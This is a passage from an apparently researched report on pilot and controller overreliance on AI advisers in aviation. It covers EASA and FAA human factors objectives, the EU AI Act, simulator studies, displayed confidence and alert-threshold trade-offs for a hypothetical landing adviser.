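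| Pilot's criterion in service | Wrong marks accepted | Right marks rejected | Uncaught errors per 100,000 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56, as in the trial | 30% | 5% | 3 |
| 1.56, a moderate shift | 68% | 0.4% | 7 |
| 3.79, the full adjustment | 99.7% | almost none | 10 |

In the bottom row, the pilot accepts nearly everything and her check adds almost no protection. Real pilots probably wouldn't go nearly this far, because a collision matters far more to them in the air than in a simulator, and their procedure requires them to look. But even the moderate shift more than doubles uncaught errors. Because of this shift, making the adviser ten times as accurate might also reduce uncaught errors by less than a factor of ten.

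The calculation assumes that the pilot looks at the pad as carefully as before. The 1993 experiment on automation monitoring suggests that she might look less carefully, because people who also had other tasks detected far fewer failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. Her sensitivity could then fall while her criterion rises.

The AI and the pilot may also miss obstacles in the same scenes, such as a pad in low sun or a grey trolley on a grey pad. If researchers simulate an AI error by placing a bright red box on the pad and forcing the display to show CLEAR, most pilots will see the box, and the trial will underestimate how many real errors pilots would miss. Test scenes should come from cases the AI got wrong, where developers have collected them.

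A better design shows each pilot a long run of correct marks, then one false mark without warning. Each pilot can be tested only once, because she will be on guard afterwards, so 60 tests require 60 pilots, which is a lot for a simulator programme. Seeing correct marks for an afternoon is also a poor substitute for seeing them for two years.

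## What EASA and the FAA ask applicants to show

A manufacturer is unlikely to recruit 60 pilots and test each once unless an authority asks for that evidence. EASA's requests are more detailed than the FAA's. The human factors chapter of Issue 02 of EASA's AI Concept Paper lists numbered objectives for applicants, most with an "anticipated means of compliance", a suggested way to show that the applicant has met the objective. The objectives have no legal force, but EASA is basing its future rules on them, according to *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, its terms of reference for that rulemaking.

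The FAA's roadmap gives principles for AI but no numbered objectives of this kind, so American applicants work mainly from general rules such as sections 1302 and 1309.

### EASA's human factors objectives

For cockpits, EASA can build on section 1302, which has equivalents for helicopters and, through a special condition, for VTOL aircraft. Air traffic control has no such basis, because the EU regulation on air traffic management covers controllers' fatigue, stress and rosters but sets no human factors requirements for the design of their equipment. Anyone who changes an air traffic control system must assess how the change affects people for safety purposes, though "not necessarily from a human factors perspective". EASA refers applicants to existing material such as SESAR's assessment process, which did not prompt the conflict-detection team to check for excessive trust.

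EASA's objectives for applicants depend on the AI level. At Level 1A, EASA considers existing guidelines for interface design sufficient. It adds objectives on explanations at Level 1B and the remaining objectives at Level 2. The table gives examples, with levels that follow this general division and EASA's definitions of cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B).

| Topic | Objective | What the applicant should ensure | AI level |
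|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | EXP-12 | Users can judge from the explanation whether a decision or action is appropriate | 1B and above |
| Explanations | EXP-13 | The amount of detail suits the task, the situation, the user's expertise and their trust in the system | 1B and above |
| Explanations | EXP-15 | The explanation comes at a suitable time, given the urgency | 1B and above |
| Teaming | HF-04 | The system asks the user to cross-check its decisions where procedures require validation | 2A and 2B |
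| Teaming | HF-05 | The system recognises a poor strategy, argues for a better one and accepts rejection | 2B |
| Teaming | HF-09 | The system can change who does which task, or accept such a change | 2B |
| Speech | HF-11 | The system tells users that they may have misunderstood it | 2A and 2B |
| Speech | HF-15 | The system gives information about its capabilities and limitations | 2A and 2B |
| Gestures | HF-18 | The system ignores unintentional gestures | 2A and 2B |
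| Errors | HF-27 | The design makes errors in teamwork between person and AI less likely | 2A and 2B |
| Errors | HF-29 | Users have a chance to detect errors they make with the system | 2A and 2B |
| Failures | HF-31 | The system diagnoses a failure and presents the relevant information | 2A and 2B |
| Failures | HF-32 | The system proposes a solution to the failure | 2A and 2B |

Under this division, the maker of the landing adviser, a Level 1B system, only has to provide useful explanations and meet the existing cockpit rules. The objectives on errors begin at the next level up. But in the 18 experiments described earlier, problems usually began with the step from 1A to 1B.

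### Explanations

EASA separates the explanations that engineers and investigators need from "operational explainability", the information that helps a pilot or controller understand how the system reached its result. Of the chapter's objectives, EXP-12 comes closest to making appropriate reliance a goal, because it ties the explanation to the user's ability to judge the output. EASA suggests that an explanation might include the system's goal, the assumptions behind its training, its usual way of reasoning, the circumstances it considered, any trade-offs it made and the sources of its data.

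For the landing adviser, the explanation might be an outline of the area the system searched and a note that it used only the camera. If the outline stopped short of the edge of the pad, the pilot would know to check the edge herself. If it included the corner with the trolley, the display would look thorough even though the mark was wrong. In EXP-17, EASA asks applicants to ensure that explanations are valid, but it suggests no means of showing this.

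Under EXP-13, EASA accepts that long explanations take effort to absorb, so experienced users and urgent situations may call for shorter ones. It also notes that users who trust the system might accept less detail, while users with low trust might want more. Designing to this guidance is risky because the pilot who has seen thousands of correct marks would get the least information, although she is probably the most likely to accept a false one. EXP-16 lets users ask for more detail, but a pilot who already believes the mark has no reason to ask.

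Under EXP-15, the timing objective, when a system should explain itself depends on what it is about to do. In EASA's example, a system that can lower the undercarriage should inform the crew beforehand, because the change affects how the aircraft flies. When time is critical, EASA sees no benefit in an explanation during the event. Much of the explanation then has to come through training, an approach EASA calls "latent explainability". A pilot 18 seconds from the pad would rely largely on what she learned in a classroom about low sun and grey objects.

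Other objectives cover how the system monitors its own limits. The applicant should design it to estimate its confidence in each output (EXP-04) and to check that its inputs are within the conditions for which its performance is guaranteed (EXP-05). Training and instructions should include procedures for handling the results of this monitoring (EXP-18). These objectives address the hardest part of the false CLEAR, which is that no alert sounds because no component has failed. A monitor that flagged the evening light as unfamiliar could remove the mark. However, a monitor may also mistake a grey trolley on a grey pad for an ordinary empty pad.

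EASA also discusses explanations as one of several things that build trust, but says that an explanation warning the user of a malfunction "will not positively influence" trust. Such an explanation should not increase trust if the user is to rely on the system appropriately.

### Working and talking together

Many safety-critical tasks require a second person to check the first. Under HF-04, EASA wants an AI system to preserve this check by asking the user to validate its decisions where procedures call for it. EASA suggests giving the user timely information and enough time to intervene, and designing the system to keep the user aware of the situation. At Level 2A, EASA asks for feedback that lets the user "double check or veto" the system's decisions. The remote-tower assistant could arguably satisfy that wording even if the controller was looking at another screen.

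Under HF-02, EASA asks for a system that reinforces the user's situation awareness. EASA reasons that the system can monitor more parameters than a person, so it is "not unreasonable" to expect users to consult it. This is sensible when the system is right, but a pilot who builds her picture of the situation from the system's output has no independent view to check it against, which is how automation bias works.

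Under HF-05, the system must be able to disagree with its user. EASA's example is a user under stress who fixes on one plan and stops considering others. The system would compare the likely outcomes of that plan and its alternatives, such as time, workload and distance flown, then propose an alternative and give its reasons. The user could accept or reject the proposal. Under HF-07, the system must also be able to detect poor decisions in urgent situations, partly from signs such as stress in the user's voice.

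Both objectives could prevent accidents when the system has the better plan. But a persuasive system could also talk a pilot out of a better plan, which would be overreliance. A fair evaluation would therefore include scenarios in which the system argues for the worse option. EASA does ask that the system be able to act on a rejection, but that protects only pilots who reject the system's plan.

HF-09 covers changes during a flight in how the pilot and the system divide the work. In EASA's examples, the pilot hands over radio communication for the rest of the flight, or asks the system to make one check while she is talking to a controller. EASA expects the pilot and the system each to know how much the other understands of the situation.

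EASA weighs natural speech against a fixed vocabulary like the one pilots use on the radio. Natural speech needs no special training but is easier to misunderstand. Fixed phrases reduce errors but take memory and effort. To meet HF-11, the system might compare the user's replies and control inputs with the message it gave, then repeat or rephrase the message if they do not match. If speech recognition degrades, the user needs another way to interact, such as a screen or a cursor. EASA does not consider a mute button sufficient.

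HF-15 deals most directly with overreliance. Because a human-like voice can make a system seem more capable than it is, EASA warns of "erroneous optimistic confidence and premature enthusiasm" among users and wants the system to provide information about its limits. The FAA has the same concern when it tells the industry not to treat AI as a person. The FAA tries to prevent the impression, whereas EASA allows systems to converse with users and asks for a correction. Users who hear the same statement about limitations often enough could easily start to ignore it.

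Under the guidance on gestures, designers should not require a gesture when the user's hands are busy. Opposite commands should have opposite gestures, such as a finger pointing up to climb and down to descend. The system also has to distinguish gesture commands from the movements people make while they talk (HF-18).

### Errors and failures

EASA lists overreliance first among the ways AI may introduce new errors. It expects that as systems become more reliable and more common, people will rely on them "without fully understanding their limitations or potential failure modes". It describes errors of commission, in which users trust a wrong output without evaluating it critically, and expects these to become more likely from Level 1B to 2A and again from 2A to 2B. Its errors of omission differ somewhat from those in Skitka's experiments, as they happen when the user believes the system will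 do a task that is actually the user's.

The means of compliance for HF-27 are well suited to addressing errors of omission. The applicant should make clear to the user exactly which tasks the system is responsible for and which she is. Where an AI system replaces a person, the operator's procedures need to be reviewed to ensure "at least the same level of effectiveness as with two ..."

The suggestions for errors of commission are much thinner. EASA says the objectives cover all the kinds of error it describes, but the means for HF-28 and HF-29 mostly concern mistakes in the user's input. For instance, the system could read an entry back before acting on it, reject letters in a numeric field, or alert the crew that they have not made an expected frequency change. These features are useful, but they would not help a pilot who lands on a false CLEAR, because she enters nothing.

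In the means of compliance for its error objectives, EASA does not ask applicants to show users wrong outputs and count how many they accept. An applicant could run such a trial under HF-26, where EASA asks for analysis of likely human errors and testing with a wide range of users, but could also satisfy that wording with tests in which the AI was always right.

The objectives on failures assume that the system can detect when it has failed. Under HF-31, the system should tell the user what went wrong, why, and how it affects the output. Under HF-32, it should offer her an alternative, such as a backup system or a manual procedure. Under HF-33, it should help carry out the solution once she has confirmed it.

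For complex abnormal situations, the system should also, under HF-06, be able to tell whether it has stopped working, is working with unreliable information, or is working but "providing inappropriate output". A false CLEAR is in the last category. An adviser that could recognise its own false CLEARs would not show them, so the objective makes sense only if some other source of information reveals the error.

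If an applicant cannot fully explain or assure a trained model, EASA allows for safety risk mitigation, in which a separate function can monitor the model's output and switch to a conventional backup. EASA lets this mitigation make up for gaps in the explanations or in the assurance of the learning process, but not for gaps in the safety assessment or the ethics-based objectives.

### From ethics to human factors

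Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper explicitly prohibits overreliance only in its ethics-based assessment. Objective ET-02 asks applicants to ensure that a system "bears no risk of creating over-reliance", and the same sentence covers attachment, addictive behaviour and manipulation of the user. The simulator studies found overreliance with plain gauges and text messages, but this grouping makes it look like a harm caused by seductive products.

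EASA has since moved overreliance out of its ethics objective and into human factors for AI (HF4AI). David Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, presented the change in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, on a slide about adapting the ethics objectives for the new rules. The agency would keep the objective, with "Overreliance pushed to HF4AI". In a second presentation by Waller, *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, the objective no longer mentions overreliance. For Level 2 systems, the applicant should ensure "no risk of creating attachment", addictive behaviour or manipulation.

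Moving overreliance from ethics to human factors has a clear advantage, because human factors specialists have simulators, test pilots and methods for counting errors, while an ethics reviewer usually has a questionnaire. Overreliance also affects safety directly, so it belongs with the other evidence about crews. It could also have been left out at Level 1, since the remaining ethics sentence applies only to Level 2.

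The move risks turning a named prohibition into a general concern. Issue 02 already listed overreliance among its human factors error types but set no specific test for it. If the new rules do the same, the move will have removed the one sentence that an authority could cite against an applicant. If they include an objective for overreliance at Level 1B and above, with trials that contain wrong outputs, applicants will have a harder but much clearer task.

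### The proposed rules

The proposal NPA 2025-07 carries this work forward. The Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) gives its full title, which covers detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material on AI trustworthiness. Detailed specifications are the technical standards, acceptable means of compliance are ways of meeting them that the authority has agreed to in advance, and guidance material explains them. On the proposal's web page, EASA says it expects the new material to maintain the current level of safety.

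The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and is not specific to any kind of aircraft or service. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and build the framework into the regulations for each area of aviation. EASA lists these regulations in its terms of reference, including the rules for pilots, controllers, air operations, drones and air traffic services, and the framework for VTOL aircraft and air taxis.

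The second proposal was late, or at least not yet public, by September 2026, when Ryan still described it as forthcoming. In its paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities that month, EASA listed the first proposal and proposed Issue 03 among its recent work, but not a second proposal. Until that step is complete, the general specifications will have little effect on air taxis, because the rules for their design, operators and pilots will not refer to them.

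EASA opened the first proposal for three months of comments in November 2025 and had not published its responses by September 2026. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems, whose inputs and decisions people cannot understand or track, unsuitable for such uses. The association also argued that calling a system AI does not justify less control or understanding. In January, during the consultation, *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (de Vos, 2026) reported on a joint position paper in which the ECA and the international pilots' federation IFALPA insist on human control.

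The pilots have good reason to want systems they can understand, and such systems would also help investigators. But transparency alone would not prevent overreliance. The students in Skitka's study followed most of the wrong directives even though they could see evidence that contradicted them. Human control also offers less protection if the person in control seldom disagrees with the machine.

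In EASA's ethics survey of 231 professionals, the share who saw a need for some kind of regulation ranged from 80.5% for software that assigns airlines to terminals to 98.3% for teaming with AI, according to Waller's summary. Most respondents were senior people already working with AI systems, and about a fifth worked for national authorities, so they may not represent line pilots or controllers.

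Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which EASA calls the last one planned under the current roadmap, extends the guidance to Level 3, but its announcement does not mention overreliance. In Issue 02, EASA expected "very high change" in the user's job at Level 3A, where oversight is not permanent, and expected to need human factors guidance beyond that for Level 2. A supervisor who acts only on alerts sees few recommendations, so she has little chance to accept a wrong one, but she could overrely by assuming that no alert means no problem. At Level 3B there is no user, and EASA sees no need for explanations during the operation.

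### How the AI Act reaches aviation

EASA's attention to overreliance comes partly from the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in Chapter III, Section 2. In a passage that Waller cites, Article 14 of that section, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the ...". The Act calls this tendency automation bias and singles out systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions, which describes the landing adviser well.

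Aviation has its own safety law, so Article 14 affects aircraft manufacturers only indirectly, through Article 108. EASA notes that this article amends the Basic Regulation, which defines the agency's powers. Article 108 requires the European Commission to take the requirements of Section 2 into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI systems that serve as safety components. EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 in response to that section.

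*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date applies to AI in products, such as aircraft, that other EU safety laws already cover. Even then, an air taxi maker's detailed duties will come from the aviation rules, so the relevant date for the maker is when the EU adopts those rules.

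ET-02 required applicants to ensure there was no risk of overreliance, but Article 14 only requires providers to make it possible for people to remain aware of the tendency to overrely. On a generous reading, a warning in the manual and an hour of training might meet Article 14. Awareness is also a doubtful safeguard by itself, since Skitka's students overrelied on the aid even though she had warned them it could be wrong.

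### American guidance for air traffic systems

The closest American counterpart to EASA's chapter, *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025), covers a different kind of system, the kind that the FAA itself uses in air traffic control, traffic flow management and maintenance. It concentrates on decision support tools, which generate alerts, help diagnose faults or recommend plans, for example to resolve a conflict.

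The guidance is for human factors specialists, AI developers, systems engineers and programme managers who research, build or buy these systems. It therefore has a different standing from EASA's document. It adds nothing to the certification requirements, so a company seeking approval for an aircraft can ignore it. But if a company is selling a conflict-resolution tool to the FAA, the agency could write parts of the guidance into the contract. The FAA also employs the controllers who would use the tool, so it would bear the consequences of a poor design.

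The two documents complement each other in scope. Most decision support tools would be Level 1 on EASA's scale, where EASA asks for the least beyond existing practice, and European air traffic control has no general human factors rule for equipment. Smith and colleagues focus mainly on these tools. European designers of controller aids could use the American guidance to fill part of that gap, although no European authority would require it.

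### No numerical limit

Issue 02, Article 14 and the FAA's circular on safety assessment set no maximum rate at which users may follow wrong outputs, and EASA's public summaries of the 2025 proposal and of proposed Issue 03 mention none. The omission is deliberate, at least for cockpits. In summarising its guidance on section 1302, EASA says it is "impossible to predict the probabilities of error", and the FAA also thinks it infeasible to calculate how often crews will make mistakes.

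Read literally, ET-02 set a limit of zero overreliance. No trial could show that an applicant had met it, because even if 60 tests found no overreliance, the true rate could still be nearly 5%. The limit would also exclude most useful systems, because people save time with an adviser by not repeating all its work, and they may over-rely on whatever they leave unchecked. The only workable reading is that applicants should identify the risk and reduce it as far as the system's use requires.

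The comparison with "two human team members" in HF-27 is more practical because researchers could measure it, by counting how many errors a second pilot catches and how many a pilot catches with the AI in that role. The benchmark may be lower than it sounds, because a second person did not remove automation bias in the experiments described earlier. An air taxi designed for one pilot from the start also has no two-person crew to compare with.

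### What an applicant would have to argue

Where no limit exists, the applicant has to propose one and defend it. In its September 2026 paper, EASA offers authorities a set of questions for early discussions. They are suggestions, and EASA says it does not expect other regions to copy its model, but they show which points an applicant must be able to defend. Authorities might ask what decision the system may influence, what nobody should use it for, whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, and what test evidence they need to see for themselves. The most demanding question for the landing adviser is "Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations?"

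EASA's principle for AI tools used by aviation companies, such as software that helps engineers, can also help in judging cockpit equipment, though it was not written for that purpose. A tool may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such verification, EASA wants assurance that matches the risk. A three-second look at a camera picture late in a busy approach is much closer to reliance than to full verification.

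The manufacturer has a strong incentive to claim that the pilot will catch a false CLEAR from the adviser. In Issue 02, EASA says it will at first accept only applications whose AI components contain nothing at design assurance levels A or B, the levels for failures with catastrophic or hazardous effects. If the analysts assume the pilot will catch the error, they may rate it as major, which normally leads to level C. If they don't, they must treat the error as potentially fatal, and EASA won't at first accept the application. The assumption about the pilot therefore determines both whether the application can go forward and how reliable the equipment must be.

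An applicant can turn this into a number by working backwards from the accident. The highest acceptable overreliance rate is the highest acceptable rate of uncaught errors divided by the rate at which the AI is wrong:

maximum P(accept | AI wrong) = acceptable P(uncaught error) ÷ P(AI wrong)

The next table applies this to the adviser, treating the FAA's guideline rates for hazardous and catastrophic failures as limits per approach. It also shows how many false marks pilots would have to catch in a row to demonstrate the result with 95% confidence.

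| How often the adviser shows a false CLEAR | Highest overreliance rate if the limit is 1 in 10 million | False marks to catch in a row | Highest overreliance rate if the limit is 1 in a billion | False marks to catch in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 approaches | 0.1% | 3,000 | 0.001% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 approaches | 1% | 300 | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million approaches | 10% | 30 | 0.1% | 3,000 |

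Only the 30 marks in the bottom row are easily within reach of a simulator programme that tests each pilot once, and even that trial would have to reproduce the long run of correct marks that comes before a false one in service. The limits come from large aeroplanes, and an authority might accept a different one for a four-passenger aircraft. But even with a different limit, nobody could prove that pilots are good enough to make up for an adviser that is often wrong.

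The applicant is therefore better off reducing the number of false marks that reach the pilot. EASA's safety risk mitigation allows a conventional monitor to check the output for this purpose. For example, a laser sensor could measure the height of everything on the pad and remove the CLEAR mark whenever something stood above the surface. If it caught 99 of every 100 false marks, the adviser would move from the top row to the bottom one, and the trial for the hazardous limit would shrink from 3,000 marks to 30. The applicant would have to show that the sensor does not miss the same objects as the camera. An engineer can test that with trolleys on a pad, and the result does not depend on how carefully a pilot checks the pad after two years of correct marks.

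## Design, procedures and training against overreliance

A conventional monitor removes only the false marks that its sensor can detect. The rest reach the pilot, whose chance of catching one depends on what the display shows, what the procedure requires and what she has practised. Of the three, display design has the most direct evidence from working pilots, much of it from research on diversions, in which a crew has to choose another airport.

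### Continuous support in place of a recommendation

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) gave 32 professional pilots from four German airlines a tablet that listed nearby airports with their runways, weather and flying time. The pilots flew an Airbus A320 in a desktop simulator and chose an airport after an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack and the closure of their destination.

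Eight pilots used each of four versions. The first had no AI, and the second recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. The third, which the team calls continuous support, marked possible problems at the surrounding airports in yellow and red throughout the flight but made no recommendations. The fourth combined marks in normal flight with recommendations in an emergency. The "AI" was a hand-tuned scoring formula without machine learning, but pilots would have found its rankings about as hard to trace as those of a machine-learning model.

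In the third scenario, which contained the trap, a power cut closed Hamburg about an hour before landing, and the system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. Other aircraft bound for Hamburg also needed somewhere to land, and Hanover filled up in the real event behind the scenario. The system did not account for traffic, and the team had told the pilots that it used only what was in the table. Pilots overrelied on the system if they chose Hanover without thinking about traffic.

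| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Rejected Hanover because of traffic | Average time saved after the engine failure, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Pilots who saw recommendations were six times as likely to overrely as pilots without AI. The groups were so small that the plausible range runs from roughly no difference to 39 times, although the team's one-sided test found the increase significant (p = 0.02). The smaller increases with continuous support and with the combination could be chance. Their apparent advantage over plain recommendations could also be chance, with p-values of about 0.30 for continuous support and 0.16 for the combination on the same test. Zhang and Reicherts (2025),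 in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, later summarised the result as less overreliance. The data lean that way, but a study of 32 pilots is too small to establish it.

The time savings after the engine failure are better supported, although the 85 seconds saved with recommendations fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.066). In the medical emergency, pilots were 82 seconds faster with the combined version than with recommendations alone, a difference that was also borderline. Many pilots who had followed the marks were already considering Casablanca, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Pilots who saw the same recommendation without that preparation had to check it first. No version saved significant time when Hamburg closed and there was no time pressure.

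The marks could also mislead pilots. The system marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's. Pilots without AI dismissed the wet runway briefly or didn't mention it, while many who saw the red found it hard to ignore even though they thought the runway was fine. The preparation also helped less when the emergency was not the kind pilots had planned for.

Each pilot used the system for a single session, so the experiment doesn't show whether any benefit lasts. Zhang and Reicherts report that in another of their studies, overreliance on recommendations grew with repeated use, even when the sessions were short and spread over a longer period.

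### Explanations

In their review of earlier research, Zhang and colleagues report that explanations tend to induce blind trust, even among experts, rather than help users spot bad recommendations by their bad reasons, as intended. They cite one study in which explanations reduced overreliance under certain conditions, but doubt that those conditions often hold in real use.

The Hanover case helps show why. The tablet did explain its recommendation, with a table that listed each criterion and coloured the ones an airport failed or barely met. Every entry could be correct and Hanover could still be a poor choice, because the table left out the factor that caused the problem. A pilot who checked every entry would have become more confident in the recommendation.

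Explanations should therefore help when a person can check them faster than she could redo the task, and when the check can expose the error. After the sessions, 17 of the 32 pilots asked what the system took into account, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three asked why it had recommended a particular airport. A column reading "traffic: not checked" would show pilots what the system leaves out at the moment of the decision instead of in a briefing beforehand, but the team did not test one.

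Other studies have measured pilots' opinions of explanations. Ternus (2024), in a master's thesis on a cockpit adviser at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, compared two groups shown different amounts of explanatory detail. The extra detail made no significant difference to how trustworthy the system seemed, except that by the second session the pilots who had it felt better informed. Ternus (2026), in *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance*, concluded that more transparency did not necessarily raise trust but helped pilots judge whether their trust was appropriate. This is encouraging, but a pilot who feels able to judge the system may still accept a wrong recommendation.

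Air traffic controllers have less use for an explanation when the advice matches their own plan, according to preliminary findings in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025). Skipping the explanation in those cases is efficient, but it does not guard against the controller and the system making the same mistake.

### Displayed confidence

A display can show the system's confidence in each output, so that users check low-confidence outputs more closely. Zhang and colleagues found this more promising than showing explanations, because earlier studies had repeatedly shown that it improved appropriate reliance. It works only if the confidence figure is calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the outputs marked "80%" are right.

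*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes how to build a calibrated and an overconfident assistant for experiments. The calibrated one draws a confidence between 50% and 95% and is right with that probability. The overconfident one shows the same figures but draws its true accuracy from a range below them. When it shows 95%, it is right only 80% of the time on average. Users can't tell the two apart from the display alone and would need to see many outcomes to notice the difference.

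Even an accurate confidence indicator can shift errors from the cases it flags to those it doesn't. Suppose the landing adviser shows ten false CLEARs in 100,000 approaches and pilots follow 30% of them, so three go uncaught. The designers add a "low confidence" label, which appears on 1,000 approaches, including six of the ten with false CLEARs. Pilots check labelled CLEARs more carefully and follow only 10% of the six false ones. If they also check unlabelled CLEARs less carefully and follow 60% of the other four, the expected number uncaught is 0.6 + 2.4, which is still three. If they check unlabelled CLEARs as carefully as before, it falls to 0.6 + 1.2, or 1.8. A test of only the labelled approaches would show a large improvement in both cases.

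### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach is to make people commit to their own answer before the system shows one. Zhang and colleagues say this was effective in earlier studies, but that users dislike it and get no help while forming their judgement.

Their own experiment slightly supports the idea. Of the eight pilots who had recommendations, three set them aside at first and thought for themselves. Two of these three were the only pilots in the group who considered traffic at Hanover. The three chose to work this way, so they may simply have been more careful pilots. One participant compared the idea to good practice between captain and first officer, in which the captain holds back an opinion so that the first officer's remains independent.

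Researchers also measure reliance by having people make a judgment before they see advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares military cadets with the general public. Participants classified an aircraft, then saw advice that was right or wrong and came with high or low confidence. They could then keep or change their classification, which shows who abandoned a correct answer.

A language model can let users work out their own plan and still help them. Zhang and Reicherts compared two assistants for an investment task. One recommended funds to buy, while the other asked for the person's own plan and then commented on it. People using the second built slightly better diversified portfolios with fewer trades, and seemed to feel that the decision was more their own. Preferences were evenly split, since writing out a plan takes effort and the recommendations offered fresher ideas. Comments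 were also hard to use when they came after people had settled on what to do.

A crew with an hour of fuel left could work this way. A pilot 18 seconds from a landing pad could use a shorter version, in which the adviser's mark appears only after she presses a button for "clear" or "blocked". If she learned to press "clear" out of habit, the extra task would have no benefit.

### Language-model assistants

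Developers are now testing language models in simulated cockpits and, occasionally, real ones. Stanford University (2026) reports that Air Force test pilots tried an iPad assistant that searches aircraft documents and returns guidance within seconds, both in a simulator and in a Learjet 25. *LeRAAT* (2025) combines live flight data, weather and manuals in a desktop simulator, and professional pilots have done an initial evaluation. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) adjusts its visual, spoken and written cues to the pilot's mental load. Eight licensed pilots in virtual reality finished preflight tasks faster with it than with a paper checklist, though the researchers call this result indicative because the group was so small.

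These tests mainly concern speed and usefulness, but for overreliance, the errors an assistant is likely to make matter more. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested language-model agents on emergency procedures for particular aircraft. The agents left out steps and relied on general aviation knowledge instead of an aircraft's own procedure. Both errors would be hard for a pilot to catch, because a checklist with a step missing looks complete and a procedure that suits most aircraft sounds right. An assistant that opened the manual page and left the pilot to work through it would save most of the searching and avoid both errors, as long as it found the right page.

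Research on control rooms has a similar gap. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) reports that a language model cited plant readings accurately, flagged implausible sensor values and gave cautious advice. It concludes that such a model can improve operators' decisions, but these checks of the model's output tell us little about how operators would respond to bad advice. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes plans to log every operator command against the recommendations of an AI assistant for a particle detector at CERN. The logs would show how often operators and the assistant agree, but not which was following the other.

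Larger cockpit trials are under way. In autumn 2025, 21 commercial pilots flew three phases of flight with and without a digital assistant from the European project JARVIS, while eye trackers recorded where they looked. The team was still evaluating its data when CORDIS described the study in *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*. The comparison should show how the assistant affects attention and workload, but measuring overreliance would also require cases in which the assistant is wrong.

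### Alert thresholds

An alert can bring a pilot's attention back to something she has stopped checking. Designers have to choose how much evidence should trigger it, and for rare errors every setting has drawbacks. The next table compares three hypothetical settings for a monitor that warns of a false CLEAR. In this example, the adviser shows a false CLEAR on one in 10,000 approaches, and the pilot makes 4,000 approaches a year.

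| Setting | False CLEARs that trigger an alert | Correct marks that trigger an alert | Alerts per pilot per year | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 0.1% | About 4 | 1 in 15 |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | About 40 | 1 in 112 |
| Sensitive | 99% | 5% | About 200 | 1 in 506 |

In theory, the sensitive setting catches nearly every false mark. But a pilot who has had 200 alerts in a year, probably none of them real, has good reason to stop responding. The strict setting produces alerts worth taking seriously but misses three in ten false marks. A better sensor would ease this trade-off, while moving the threshold only changes which error is more common.

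Letting the system learn each pilot's preferred alert threshold seems an attractive compromise. Neogi and colleagues describe an agent, built by a team led by Collins Aerospace, that learned when a pilot wanted alerts about position errors during an eVTOL landing. The errors were disagreements between satellite positioning, a laser sensor and motion sensors. The agent used reinforcement learning, with the pilot's response to each alert as the reward or penalty. After roughly 35 of 50 trials, its preference for alerting settled at about 1.70 and its preference for not alerting at about −1.60.

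The agent took 35 trials to learn from scripted pilot responses, which were perfectly consistent. The final values also depended on the starting values, and the team had no firm rule for when to stop training. False alarms fell when the agent learned separate preferences for different kinds of error and phases of flight.

An agent that learns which alerts a pilot welcomes may suppress one she needs. Suppose that reflections from buildings make the sensors disagree by a metre or two on most approaches. The pilot dismisses these alerts, and the agent learns to stay silent below three metres. When the laser sensor later develops a 2.5-metre fault, she gets no alert and assumes the sensors are working. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 landings has about a 0.35% chance of appearing in 35 trials, so the agent would almost certainly set its threshold before encountering one. In the Collins system,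 the learned preferences also influenced the decision to disable a suspect sensor.

The team proved mathematically that the system met its requirements with the learning function included. Designers could use the same method to guarantee a limit that no preference can override, and let pilots personalise the system only within that limit.

### A requirements list for design teams

Designers can also look for such problems before building anything. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* sets out 165 requirements (although its counts by area add up to 167) in eight areas, from human-centred design to an organisation's readiness to use the system. EASA's guidance shares 51 of them. The largest area, sense-making, covers situation awareness, trustworthy information, explanations and abnormal events. Thirteen requirements deal with errors and failures, and 18 with skills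 and training, including areas that EASA's guidance leaves out.

Kirwan, who wrote the paper, and his colleagues in the HAIKU project applied the list to three prototypes: the assistant for a startled pilot, the diversion assistant and the remote-tower assistant. A review usually took a full day with the design team. The review of the startle assistant raised 27 issues. The team reconsidered how the display shows whether the assistant is on, whether its guidance might interfere with other alerts in an emergency, and how the pilot keeps an overview while the assistant directs her to particular instruments.

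Finding 27 issues in a day is a good result for the time spent, and some of them directly concern overreliance. But the evidence for the list is that the design teams found it useful. Nobody measured whether pilots made fewer errors with the revised design, or whether a team with a different checklist would have found the same problems. The prototypes were also too early in development for the teams to answer many of the questions on training and organisation.

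### Assigned checks and call-outs

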